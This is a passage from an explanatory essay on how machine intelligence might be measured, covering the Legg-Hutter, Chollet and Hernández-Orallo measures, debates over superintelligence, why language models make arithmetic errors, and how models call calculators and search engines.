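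- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it. A random string of the same length almost certainly has no short program.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- **Υ(π)**, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

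Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because infinitely many environments cannot all have equal shares of a finite total. They favoured simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation of the evidence is usually the best. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Almost everyone continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

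Suppose there are only four environments, with complexities of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and arithmetic is the third. Their weights are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. A calculator that is perfect at arithmetic and useless elsewhere scores

1 × 0.125 = 0.125.

An agent that earns 0.6 of the reward in all four scores

0.6 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625) = 0.5625.

Suppose instead that arithmetic is the simplest of the four. The calculator's score rises to 0.5, although the calculator itself is unchanged. It still trails the agent that scores 0.6 everywhere, but it overtakes a slightly weaker agent that scores 0.5 everywhere, whose total is about 0.469. Under the original weights, that weaker agent would have scored nearly four times as high as the calculator, so which of the two ranks higher depends entirely on the weight given to arithmetic.

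Legg and Hutter used complexity to set the weights so that they wouldn't depend on anyone's opinion, but complexity depends on the language the programs are written in. An arithmetic environment takes a shorter program on a computer with a built-in adder than on one without. Legg and Hutter admitted that changing the "reference machine" can change how agents rank, though they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple. But in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

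Simple environments also dominate the total. In the toy case, the simplest one accounts for more than half of the available score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) similarly objects that, in the full measure, environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score, even though nearly all environments are more complex. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports including a wide range of environments but rejects weighting them by Occam's razor.

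The measure gives specialised machines very low scores. Legg and Hutter ranked Deep Blue below a program that only keeps a table of how much reward has followed each action, usually repeats the action that has brought the most reward, and occasionally tries something at random. That program can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment, while Deep Blue does well only at chess, which has a small weight because it is complex. Because much of the human brain deals with sights and sounds, they were unsure whether a person would score much higher than some learning programs in abstract environments.

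On this scale, narrow and general systems differ in amount, but improving a narrow system hardly raises its score. The toy calculator is already perfect at arithmetic, so a better calculator could not score more than 0.125 under the original weights. Even a perfect chess program could not score more than the weight given to chess. Someone can therefore accept the first-step objection and still accept that intelligence is one quantity.

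No one can calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of everything. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness describe the formula as only "asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can approach the right answer, but no one can be certain it has reached it. They estimated scores by testing agents on a random sample of short programs. The measure has lasted mainly as a way of defining terms. Genewein and colleagues, for example, treat progress in AI as an increase in a hypothetical Legg-Hutter score over all computable tasks or some other very broad set.

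### Chollet's efficiency of learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that a measure of intelligence should account for how a system acquired its skill. He noted that engineers can give a system as much skill as they like at a given task, either by building in knowledge or by supplying unlimited practice. Deep Blue's engineers built in knowledge by writing thousands of chess features into its evaluation function, while AlphaZero's engineers supplied practice by having it play 44 million games against itself.

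He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. The system gets more credit for tasks that differ greatly from those it has practised, and less if it started with a lot of relevant knowledge (its "priors") or needed a lot of experience. Leaving out most of the detail, his formula for one task is

(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (priors + experience).

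Suppose a girl and her brother learn an unfamiliar card game to the same standard. Each starts with 2 units of useful knowledge, but she needs 8 units of practice and he needs 98. The top of the fraction is the same for both, but the bottom, knowledge plus practice, is 10 for her and 100 for him, so her score on this task is ten times his. A calculator gets no credit because it acquires no skills; its makers built in all of its arithmetic.

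Chollet used the definition to explain why people wrongly expected a chess program to be intelligent. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and the ability to learn chess is also an ability to learn many other things. A program may reach the same skill without that ability. He therefore rejected the complaint that critics change the standard for intelligence whenever a program meets it. He thought the complaint confused the intelligence of the researchers who wrote a chess program with the program they produced.

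Chollet's definition fits some judgements about people badly. A surgeon of sixty may learn a card game more slowly than her grandson, but few people would conclude that he is more intelligent. Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skill already acquired. Chollet's definition rewards the fluid kind. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but questions whether the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to it. The definition also fits superintelligence badly, because Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance. A machine that outperformed people at nearly everything would still be a superintelligence if it had learned slowly and at vast expense.

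Chollet's number also depends on the range of tasks. He chose a human range and designed a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to test it. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The puzzles assume only basic knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as what an object is. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, verified a score of 97.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on the first version. By Chollet's definition, that score indicates less intelligence if the model practised on many similar puzzles, so interpreting it requires knowing how the model was trained.

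### Measuring breadth separately from skill

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used two numbers, capability and generality, instead of one. They arranged problems by difficulty and plotted the share an agent solved at each level. Capability is the area under the curve. Generality depends on how the agent's successes are spread across the levels. An agent that solves every problem up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it is perfectly general, whether that level is high or low.

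Take a test that is half arithmetic and half reading, with difficulties from 0 to 4. A schoolgirl solves every problem of both kinds up to difficulty 2 and none above. A calculator solves all the sums, however hard, and none of the reading. Her curve has a height of 1 and a length of 2, and the calculator's has a height of 0.5 and a length of 4, so both have a capability of 2. The average difficulty of the problems they solve is 1 for her and 2 for the calculator. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues combine these figures into a "spread":

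√((2 × average difficulty − capability) × capability)

The schoolgirl's spread is √((2 − 2) × 2) = 0, and the calculator's is √((4 − 2) × 2) = 2. Generality is 1 divided by the spread, so hers is infinite and the calculator's is 0.5. This measure shows that the calculator is missing something without anyone sorting the problems into subjects. It also applies to a single agent, whereas g requires a population.

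In one of their experiments, 48 people and 12 programs tried to fill in the missing letter in letter series. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet solved some difficult series but failed at easy ones with other patterns. These two programs had high capability but were less general than most of the people. On another test, simple learning programs were more general than people.

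The result still depends on what the test contains. If the test had only sums, the calculator might solve every one that fits on its display and look perfectly general. Someone also has to rate each problem's difficulty, and a sum that is difficult for a person may be trivial for a machine.

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) also separated skill from breadth, using the grid that classes AlphaFold as superhuman but narrow. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the middle grades compare a system with skilled adults, and only the lowest grade of AI, "emerging", compares it with an unskilled person. The word "skilled" makes a large difference because a program that knew only a little Danish could translate it better than most adults, who know none.

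Calculator software has no grade in the grid, as the version on the blog Zbigatron shows. This is hard to reconcile with the principle in the Montreal summary that levels should depend on capabilities, not processes. Leaving the calculator out because it follows fixed rules means judging it by its process, and Deep Blue gets a high grade even though people also wrote its evaluation rules. Morris and colleagues could put the calculator in the superhuman narrow box, since a place there implies nothing about the general column.

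The question of weights returns in the general column, because the position of a system that writes well but plans badly depends on how much each ability counts. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on the grid with a list of the aspects of human cognition that a general system should match. The list makes it easier to see which abilities a system lacks, but it does not determine how to weigh them against one another.

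### Whether "smarter than humans" means anything

Kelly argued in 2017 that intelligence has many dimensions and can't be placed on a single scale, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He complained that people picture intelligence like loudness, rising from a small animal to a genius and then to a superintelligence. He challenged readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, and said that no scientific evidence supports any such ranking. He compared the single scale to the old picture of evolution as a ladder from fish up to people, although every living species has been evolving for equally long.

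The computer scientist Edward Felten replied in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. He left open whether intelligence has one dimension or many, but denied that the conclusion follows even if it has many. Playing centre field in baseball requires separate skills: running, throwing, judging pitches and hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is far better at the job than Felten, because each is far better at every part of it. Likewise, a machine could be more intelligent than a person by being better in every dimension.

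Felten is right about that, and his argument also avoids the difficulty with weights. An agent that does better than another in every environment gets the higher total whatever the weights are, provided none is negative. A commenter on his post objected that everyone knows the component skills of a centre fielder, while nobody has an agreed list for intelligence. But the comparison may not require a complete list, because a machine that beat people at every mental task anyone could think of would be smarter than them in any ordinary sense.

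His argument gives no way to rank a calculator against a person, since each is better at something, or to rank most animals. Superintelligence can therefore be a meaningful idea even if no single scale covers everything below it. Kelly could reply that no machine will ever be better than humans in every dimension, because every design involves trade-offs. But that is a prediction about machines, and if it is correct, calling a machine "smarter than humans" would be false rather than meaningless.

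Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a more careful case against the scale. They accept that general intelligence comes in degrees, but hold that no single number can represent it without arbitrary choices. Suppose someone lists all the kinds of mental task, gives each a weight, and calculates that a system has an intelligence of 3.56. There will always be another method that is about as plausible and gives a very different figure. Even the choice of tasks is arbitrary. For example, seeing the objects on a cluttered table takes a great deal of mental processing, but there is no obvious reason to put it in the same total as verbal puzzles, or to leave it out.

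They expect AI to have what they call "strange intelligence", a jagged profile of abilities unlike any person's. If so, a sceptic who finds a program confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle has found a blind spot, and people have blind spots too, as optical illusions show. The high IQ score that an enthusiast reports measures performance on one kind of test. Either result might be enough to rank the system if intelligence were a single quantity.

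A number can be useful even when the weights behind it are arbitrary. A consumer price index depends on which goods the statisticians include and how much of each, and no choice is the only correct one. When nearly all prices rise, nearly every reasonable index rises too, but when bread doubles in price and rent halves, some indexes rise and others fall. A calculator is like the second case. It has an enormous score in arithmetic and none elsewhere, so its position on a single scale depends on the weights more than almost anything else's does. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for the first case. They say that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that different abilities are only weakly correlated. Researchers can measure how strongly abilities are correlated in AI systems.

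### Whether people have general intelligence

Some critics of the scale go further and deny that even human intelligence is general. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv, 2026) argues that evolution specialised people for survival in the physical world, and that people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Its example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history. Ordinary chess software beats him easily, so the paper concludes that he is superb compared with other people but not objectively good at chess.

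They also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It states that, averaged over all possible problems, no method of searching for solutions does better than any other. A small prediction problem shows why. A lamp is on or off on each of three days, and someone who has seen the first two days has to predict the third. The rule "same as yesterday" is right in four of the eight possible histories: on-on-on, off-on-on, on-off-off and off-off-off. If all eight are equally likely, it does no better than the rule "opposite of yesterday", which is right in the other four, and knowing the first two days doesn't help.

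Goldfeder and colleagues infer from the no free lunch theorem that a definition of general intelligence covering every computable task cannot be met. The theorem gives less support to this than it seems to, because it counts every possible problem equally. In a real house, lamps mostly stay as people leave them, so predicting no change works better than predicting change. Legg and Hutter's formula, unlike the theorem, gives more weight to problems with simple descriptions. The theorem proves that a general learner must assume something about the world. But an assumption such as "things usually stay as they are" is useful for lamps, parked cars and sleeping cats, so a learner can rely on assumptions and still be very broad.

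Their argument from limited resources does not depend on the theorem. A system that uses all its computing power on one task can usually do that task better than a system that divides the same power among many. Learning several tasks can also make a system worse at each of them if the tasks compete for the same parts of a network. Kelly made a similar point with a Swiss army knife, which does many things adequately and none very well. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues looked for a related trade-off in 13 comparisons covering people, other animals and machines, and in nearly all of them found no marked tendency for more capable agents to be less general. Most of those comparisons covered only one kind of problem, such as mazes or letter series, so they are weak evidence about a machine that has to do tasks as different as predicting protein structures and folding laundry.

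LeCun had argued publicly before the paper appeared that human intelligence is not general. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in a social media post, which Goldfeder and colleagues cite, accusing LeCun of "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Universal intelligence would mean doing well at every computable task, which nobody claims people can do. Hassabis called brains "extremely general" and argued that a human brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, much as a universal Turing machine can run any program.

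Goldfeder and colleagues answer that time, memory and attention are always limited, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny part of the space of possible problems. Carlsen could in principle carry out a chess engine's instructions with pencil and paper. At one position a minute, without sleeping, he would need about 114 years to work through the 60 million positions that Stockfish examined each second in its match against AlphaZero. That is far too slow to play chess, but Hassabis's phrase "given enough time" sets no limit on the delay. By that standard, an ordinary computer would also be general before anyone had written a program for it.

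Hassabis doesn't need such a strong claim, though. People fall far short of universal intelligence, but they are far more general than a calculator. Carlsen used the same brain to learn chess and Norwegian, and he could learn draughts too. Calling both him and Stockfish "specialised" hides a difference in breadth that any reasonable measure would detect.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as the goal instead of general intelligence. A system would have it if it could learn to outperform people at anything they can do, and could also learn useful tasks they can't do. They would measure it by how fast the system learns, which is close to Chollet's measure. They don't define "useful", and anyone who does will have to decide how much each task counts.

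### Why the scores of language models rise together

Language models' abilities tend to vary together, so a single score can be useful for comparing them. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), analysed the results of 591 models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. They found positive correlations and a strong general factor, much as Spearman had in schoolchildren. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), found that one number per model accounted for about four-fifths of the variation on a set of common tests.

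The research organisation Epoch AI relies on this regularity in its Capabilities Index. It gives each model a capability and each test a difficulty and a slope, and chooses the values so that

predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

comes as close as possible to the real scores. With a slope of 1, a model of capability 3 should score about 73 per cent on a test of difficulty 2 and about 27 per cent on a test of difficulty 4. Epoch can then compare models that have never taken the same test. The formula assumes a single capability from the start, so the existence of the index is no evidence for one. The evidence is how well the predictions fit. They fit well but not perfectly. Greg Burnham of Epoch, in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), found a second pattern after the general one: some models, notably Anthropic's, were better than their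 general level at carrying out long tasks with tools, and worse at vision and mathematics.

This is evidence against the strongest form of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's position. Within this group of systems, different ways of weighting the tests will mostly produce similar rankings, but that does not show that calculators belong on the same scale. Suppose three language models score 20, 50 and 80 in arithmetic and 30, 60 and 90 in reading. The correlation is exactly 1. Adding a calculator that scores 100 in arithmetic and 0 in reading lowers it to −0.11, and adding a second, identical calculator lowers it to −0.33. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues had warned in 2021 that copies of a specialised program could distort any analysis of a population in this way. The 591 models pose the opposite problem, because many publicly available models are modified versions of a few originals, so they are likely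 to resemble one another.

Even a genuine correlation has more than one possible cause. Large public libraries have more cookery books and more law books than small ones because they have more money for both. Similarly, a company that builds a larger language model usually trains it on more text about every subject, so its scores in history and chemistry could rise together even if the two had nothing in common inside the model. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that, within a family of similar models, the general number rose steadily with the computing power used in training, which is compatible with this explanation.

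Psychologists have had the same difficulty with people. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that g, the general factor in test scores, could appear without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 small, independent abilities, and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Two tests will share about 25 abilities, half of what each one uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. Every pair of tests will be positively correlated, although no single ability contributes to all of them.

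Correlations can't show whether training in one subject improves performance in others, but an experiment can, by changing the training in one subject and measuring the effect on the rest. In *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues compared models trained with and without computer code. Adding code improved programming performance about twelvefold, reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8 per cent and general knowledge by about 4 per cent, relative to models trained on text alone. Some of what a model learns from code therefore helps in other subjects, unlike a calculator's arithmetic circuit, which helps only with arithmetic. But the gains outside programming were small, so most of the rise in scores across subjects may still come from training models on more of everything.

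## Language models that call calculators and search engines, 2016 to 2026

The 2016 post *could a digital intelligence be bad at math*, on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, called it strange to assume that a future general AI will have every skill computers already have, such as multiplying five-digit numbers instantly or beating Kasparov at chess. A hobbyist can build an adding circuit in a weekend, yet people, who have general intelligence, spend years learning to do the same sums and remain slow and careless at them. A machine that learned other things first might learn arithmetic in an equally roundabout way.

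Several commenters replied that this would hardly matter, because anyone could connect such a machine to a calculator. One objected that people can use calculators too, so the machine would gain at most a faster connection. Another answered that a calculator connected to an AI would effectively be part of it.

Language models could translate a letter, explain a joke and summarise a lease, which made them far broader than any chess program, but they often got long multiplication wrong.

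### Why language models get sums wrong

A language model produces text one token at a time, predicting each token from the ones before it. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a short run of digits. OpenAI's GPT-5 splits a number into groups of three digits from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, while 12345678 becomes 123, 456 and 78. The group 456 is worth 4,560 in the first number and 45,600 in the second. This makes arithmetic harder for the model, much as a child would have trouble adding a column of figures aligned on the left.

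In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested several leading models of 2025 on adding two numbers, with 100 problems at each length from one digit to a hundred. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and most models were already making a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. GPT-5 did better when the length was a multiple of three, so that the digits divided evenly into groups of three. Most of its mistakes looked as if one number had been shifted sideways before the addition. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the second number one place to the right gives an answer that begins 567900.

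Carrying also causes errors. A model writes the answer from left to right, but carries start on the right. The sum of 499,999 and 500,000 is 999,999, while the sum of 499,999 and 500,001 is 1,000,000, so the first digit of the answer can depend on the last digits of the numbers being added. The models were especially likely to go wrong where a column added up to exactly 9, just short of a carry, or exactly 10, just enough for one. Slipped numbers and these borderline carries together explained 63 per cent of errors by GPT-5, 88 per cent by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 92 per cent by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

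Small error rates add up over a long calculation. Multiplying two six-digit numbers by the school method takes 6 × 6 = 36 products of single digits. If a model gets each of them right 99 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all of them right with probability

0.99³⁶ ≈ 0.70.

Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers involves 400 products, and the probability of getting them all right falls to about 2 per cent. These figures are too high because they leave out the carries and the final addition. They also assume that errors are independent, an assumption that Bie and colleagues found fitted the borderline carries in their addition problems well.

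Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, scored the difficulty of a multiplication problem by multiplying its total digits by its non-zero digits. The score is 4 × 4 = 16 for 47 × 36, and 144 for two six-digit numbers without zeros. The models' accuracy was often close to zero when this score passed 100. The same problems were also given as pictures and as speech. The models recognised the numbers correctly more than 99 per cent of the time, even where they multiplied them badly, so most of the errors were in the calculation.

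The chips that run a language model do billions of multiplications for every token, but those multiplications combine the numbers that make up the network. The model has no direct way to use the same circuits to work out a sum in its text.

### How a network adds

A language model learns to add during training instead of following a procedure that a programmer wrote, so researchers have to examine the network to work out how it adds.

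Researchers began with networks small enough to understand completely. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues described one they had trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. They used the equivalent of a clock with 113 hours. The network learned to represent each number as positions on several circles, and it added two numbers by combining their angles.

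A dial with ten positions, 36 degrees apart, shows why this works. The digit 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, and 5 is at 180 degrees. Adding the angles gives the last digit of 6 + 9 = 15 without a table of sums.

Full-sized language models use something similar. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) reviews several studies in which researchers found wave-like codes for numbers. In one, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that models arrange numbers along a helix, or coil. A number's position around the coil repeats at regular intervals, as last digits do, and its position along the coil's length reflects its size.

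Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does several simple tasks. When the model added 36 and 59, one path through the network estimated the answer and another worked out the last digit exactly, according to Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). If the total is in the nineties and its last digit is 5, it must be 95.

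When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing them. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the network's computation, so the procedure may involve more than these two paths. The two paths are still a good example of the roundabout arithmetic that the LessWrong author expected.

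Representing numbers as points on circles helps much less with multiplication than with addition. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) proved in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* that no operation as simple as the one for addition turns the wave-like codes of two numbers into the code for their product. To get any part of the product right, the network has to use enough of each number's code to distinguish that number from every other. Addition doesn't require this, since the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers.

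The mistakes that models make in multiplication are far from random. Bolton and colleagues tested five small models on 16,991 problems, the largest multiplying a three-digit number by a four-digit one. One model, Qwen3.5-2B, got 56 per cent right, and its wrong answers were off by about 1 per cent on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit it gave was still correctly odd or even 93 per cent of the time, against 44 per cent by chance. The network may keep track of odd and even separately from the exact digit, but Bolton and colleagues have not yet looked inside it to check, and small models from Google and Meta did not show this odd-even pattern.

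Researchers disagree about whether language models have learned to multiply or only to recognise familiar-looking problems. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, favours the second explanation, noting that models do worst on the middle digits of a product. But anyone who used the school method and occasionally slipped would also do worst on those digits, because the middle column in a product of two three-digit numbers adds up three products and each outer column has only one. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) found that the answer depends on model size. Small models did best on the multiplications that appear most often in text, which suggests memory. Larger models erred mainly when they had to carry, often by an exact multiple of ten, as people do in long multiplication.

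### How well models do without a calculator

A model does much better if it can write out its working before it answers. Each intermediate result becomes part of the text, so the model can use it in the next step instead of having to produce the whole answer at once. Kreitner and colleagues measured the effect on eight leading models of 2025, which they told not to use any tools. The numbers had up to 15 significant digits, and an answer counted only if it was exactly right:

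| Model | Written reasoning | Addition | Multiplication | Tokens per multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | maximal | 98.4% | 97.8% | 8,749 |
| GPT-5 | minimal | 76.6% | 14.2% | 21 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | maximal | 92.4% | 63.6% | 6,921 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | none | 74.6% | 20.2% | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | maximal | 91.0% | 42.2% | 11,901 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | minimal | 82.2% | 20.6% | 101 |

GPT-5 could therefore multiply almost perfectly, but only by writing more than 400 times as much text, the equivalent of several thousand words for one multiplication. The figures may also overstate how well the companies' own models multiply, since Kreitner and colleagues could not rule out that these models used a hidden calculator.

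Language models seem bad at arithmetic mainly by comparison with calculators. Hardly anyone multiplying pairs of long numbers in their head would get 14 per cent of the answers exactly right, and most people would make mistakes even with pencil and paper. The low scores still show that a system doesn't calculate accurately just because it runs on a computer.

Kreitner and colleagues want to put something closer to a calculator inside the network. They represent each number as a single token made of the same bits that ordinary computer hardware uses, and small models trained this way learned basic arithmetic almost perfectly. For now, companies mostly keep the calculator outside the network and have the model send it requests.

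### From question to answer

A language model's use of programs such as calculators and search engines is known as tool calling. For example, a model might use a calculator when a school secretary asks what 347 chairs will cost at £48.65 each, plus 20 per cent tax.

1. A program that manages the conversation has already given the model a description of the tools available. One of them is a calculator, which takes an arithmetic expression and returns its value.
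2. Instead of an answer, the model writes a request in an agreed format. The request names the calculator and contains the expression 347 × 48.65 × 1.2.
3. The managing program recognises the format, pauses the model and sends the expression to the calculator, which returns 20257.86.
4. The program adds this number to the text, and the model continues from there. It tells the secretary that the chairs will cost £20,257.86 including tax.

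The calculator does the multiplication, but the model has to detect that the question needs it, turn the question into an expression and put the result into a sentence. If the model wrongly wrote 347 × 48.65 + 20, the calculator would correctly return 16901.55, but the answer to the question would still be wrong.

A search works the same way but takes more steps. Suppose a man asks whether his local swimming pool is open on Easter Monday. The model sends a search engine the name of the pool and the words "Easter opening hours". The engine returns a list of titles, addresses and short extracts, including the council's page and a newspaper article from three years ago. The model requests the full text of the council's page, which lists the pool as opening at ten, and replies with that time and a link to the page.

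A calculator's answer needs no checking if the request was right, but a search engine may return pages that are out of date, mistaken or dishonest. The father who looked up his son's rash had to think of a query, choose between the results and decide what they meant. A language model with a search engine can now do these things for him, though he still has to decide whether to believe the answer. In the birthday lunch example, the model can also work out that a woman whose mother can't manage stairs needs a restaurant without steps, which the search engine, route planner and calculator together could not do.

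### How much the tools add

In 2023, Timo Schick and colleagues at Meta described Toolformer, an early model that learned for itself when to use tools. They started with a model of nearly 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and had it insert possible tool requests into a large collection of ordinary text. They ran the requests and kept only those whose results made the next words easier to predict. In the sentence "The hall has 18 rows of 24 seats, so it holds 432 people", a request for 18 × 24 just before "432" helps, unlike one for 18 + 24. They then trained the model on the text with the useful requests left in.

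On three sets of arithmetic word problems, Toolformer got between 29 and 44 per cent right using a calculator. GPT-3, which was about 26 times as large and had no calculator, got between 10 and 20 per cent. Search helped less. A Wikipedia search tool improved Toolformer's answers to factual questions, but GPT-3 still did better from memory. Schick and colleagues attributed this partly to a crude search engine and partly to Toolformer's inability to try a second query if the first failed.

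More recently, Bie and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without code execution. With code execution, the model usually wrote a short program to do the addition, and it was the only system they tested whose accuracy stayed close to 100 per cent as the numbers grew. It still made some mistakes, because it sometimes failed to use the tool or copied the result wrongly. If a model sets up a sum correctly 98 per cent of the time and copies the answer correctly 99 per cent of the time, its final answer will be right about 97 per cent of the time, even if the calculator never makes a mistake.

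Results with search depend even more on the model. In 2025 Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 0.6 per cent of them correctly without web access and 1.9 per cent with it. Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that also searches the web, answered about 52 per cent. It was trained to keep searching and to change direction when a line of inquiry fails, and it had an advantage because its training included tasks of the same kind. Later agents have done better.

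### Smith's argument that superintelligence has arrived

The economist and blogger Noah Smith thinks that combinations of this kind are already superintelligent. In a 2026 essay in Asia Times, he begins with an example of the AI effect. A century ago, he writes, most people would have counted quick calculation and a good memory as intelligence. Once computers excelled at both, people began to reserve the word for what machines still could not do, such as reasoning and conversation. Language models have reached roughly human level at many of those things, and they run on computers that still excel at calculation and memory. Smith compares language models to the "last mile" of a delivery, the short final stretch without which the rest of the journey is no use to the customer.

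According to Smith, the resulting system can do things no person can, such as read a whole scientific literature in minutes and extract many of its conclusions. He grants that AI is still worse than people at some tasks, but points out that nobody concludes humans lack intelligence because chimpanzees have better working memory and rabbits have sharper hearing. He thinks AI may never be much better than a thoughtful person at recommending a film or choosing a place for lunch, but that it doesn't need to be, because its superiority comes from speed and memory.

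Smith's main evidence is from mathematics. Paul Erdős left more than a thousand conjectures, and Smith cites a report that AI tools had helped move about a hundred of them to the list of solved problems within months. In most of these cases, the AI had searched the literature and found an existing solution, or most of one. In at least two, a language model had produced an original proof with little human help.

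The opposing view is that such a system is "super" only because of its equipment. A machine that reads faster, remembers more and never tires may be doing what an ordinary mind would do with better resources, and nobody thinks a calculator is more intelligent than its owner. People who take this view can still regard the machines as dangerous, since an ordinary error does more damage when a system repeats it thousands of times before anyone notices. But they expect the danger to come from familiar mistakes made quickly and on a large scale, rather than from thoughts that no human could follow.

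Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, so a system that outperformed people in virtually every domain would qualify even if all of its advantage came from fast hardware and good tools. The equipment reply therefore does not rule out superintelligence. But the definition also requires breadth, and Smith expects only ordinary performance in matters of taste and judgement. The systems he describes are superhuman in Bostrom's sense at only some tasks, though at many more than a calculator is.

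### Whose ability it is

There is no single right way to divide the credit between a language model and a calculator for answers that need both, so measuring what each part contributes doesn't settle the dispute. Suppose a model alone solves 15 of 100 word problems, a calculator alone solves none because it can't read them, and together they solve 95. Removing the calculator loses 80 correct answers, and removing the model loses all 95. Those losses add up to 175, more than the 95 answers there were to lose, because most of the answers need both parts and are counted twice.

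However, the system gets its skill at multiplication from the calculator and its breadth from the model. If someone replaces the calculator with a search engine, the model can answer a different set of questions, but if someone replaces the model with a second calculator, nothing in the system can read a question. The equipment reply is therefore right about the school's chairs, because everything superhuman in that answer came from a device that has been beating people at multiplication for decades.

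The LessWrong commenter's objection suggests another test, in which a person gets the same tools. The secretary could type 347 × 48.65 × 1.2 into a calculator herself and get the same answer a few seconds later.

On harder searches, a person may do worse than an agent. Wei and colleagues asked people who had written questions for BrowseComp to answer one another's, using a web browser but no AI. They solved about 29 per cent and usually gave up on the rest after two hours. Deep Research did better with much the same access to the web. The question writers were not professional researchers, and a good reference librarian might have done better than they did. But both sides could use a search engine, so on this evidence the agent's advantage came from how it used the search engine and from searching for longer.

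If a person being compared with a language model is allowed to use the model, they can match it at anything by asking it. Genewein and colleagues avoided this problem by limiting the people in their comparison to the technology of 2010.

### What speed and integration add

Language models use calculators in much the same way people do, although in 2016 some commenters thought it obvious that an AI would have a far more direct connection. A model writes its request as text, waits, and reads the reply, much as the secretary does. Kreitner and colleagues count this among the drawbacks of tools. The model has to identify every calculation and wait for the result, and it cannot use the calculator while predicting a token, when an exact number might help.

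Suppose a job takes 10,000 calculations, each of which depends on the one before. A person who needs ten seconds to type each sum and read the answer would take nearly 28 hours. A model that needs two seconds for each request would take about five and a half hours, which is faster but hardly a different order of ability. The gain is much larger when the model writes a single program that runs all 10,000 calculations without stopping. A person who can program could do this too, so some of the benefit is that the model will write the program even when a person wouldn't bother.

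By working on a large scale, AI can do more than any one mathematician could, even if an ordinary mathematician could make each attempt. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Smith quotes, describes setting AI to try 20 techniques on each of 1,000 problems, a total of 20,000 attempts. A mathematician who made one attempt every working day would need about 80 years, mostly spent on problems that do not interest him. Many copies of a model could work through the list together.

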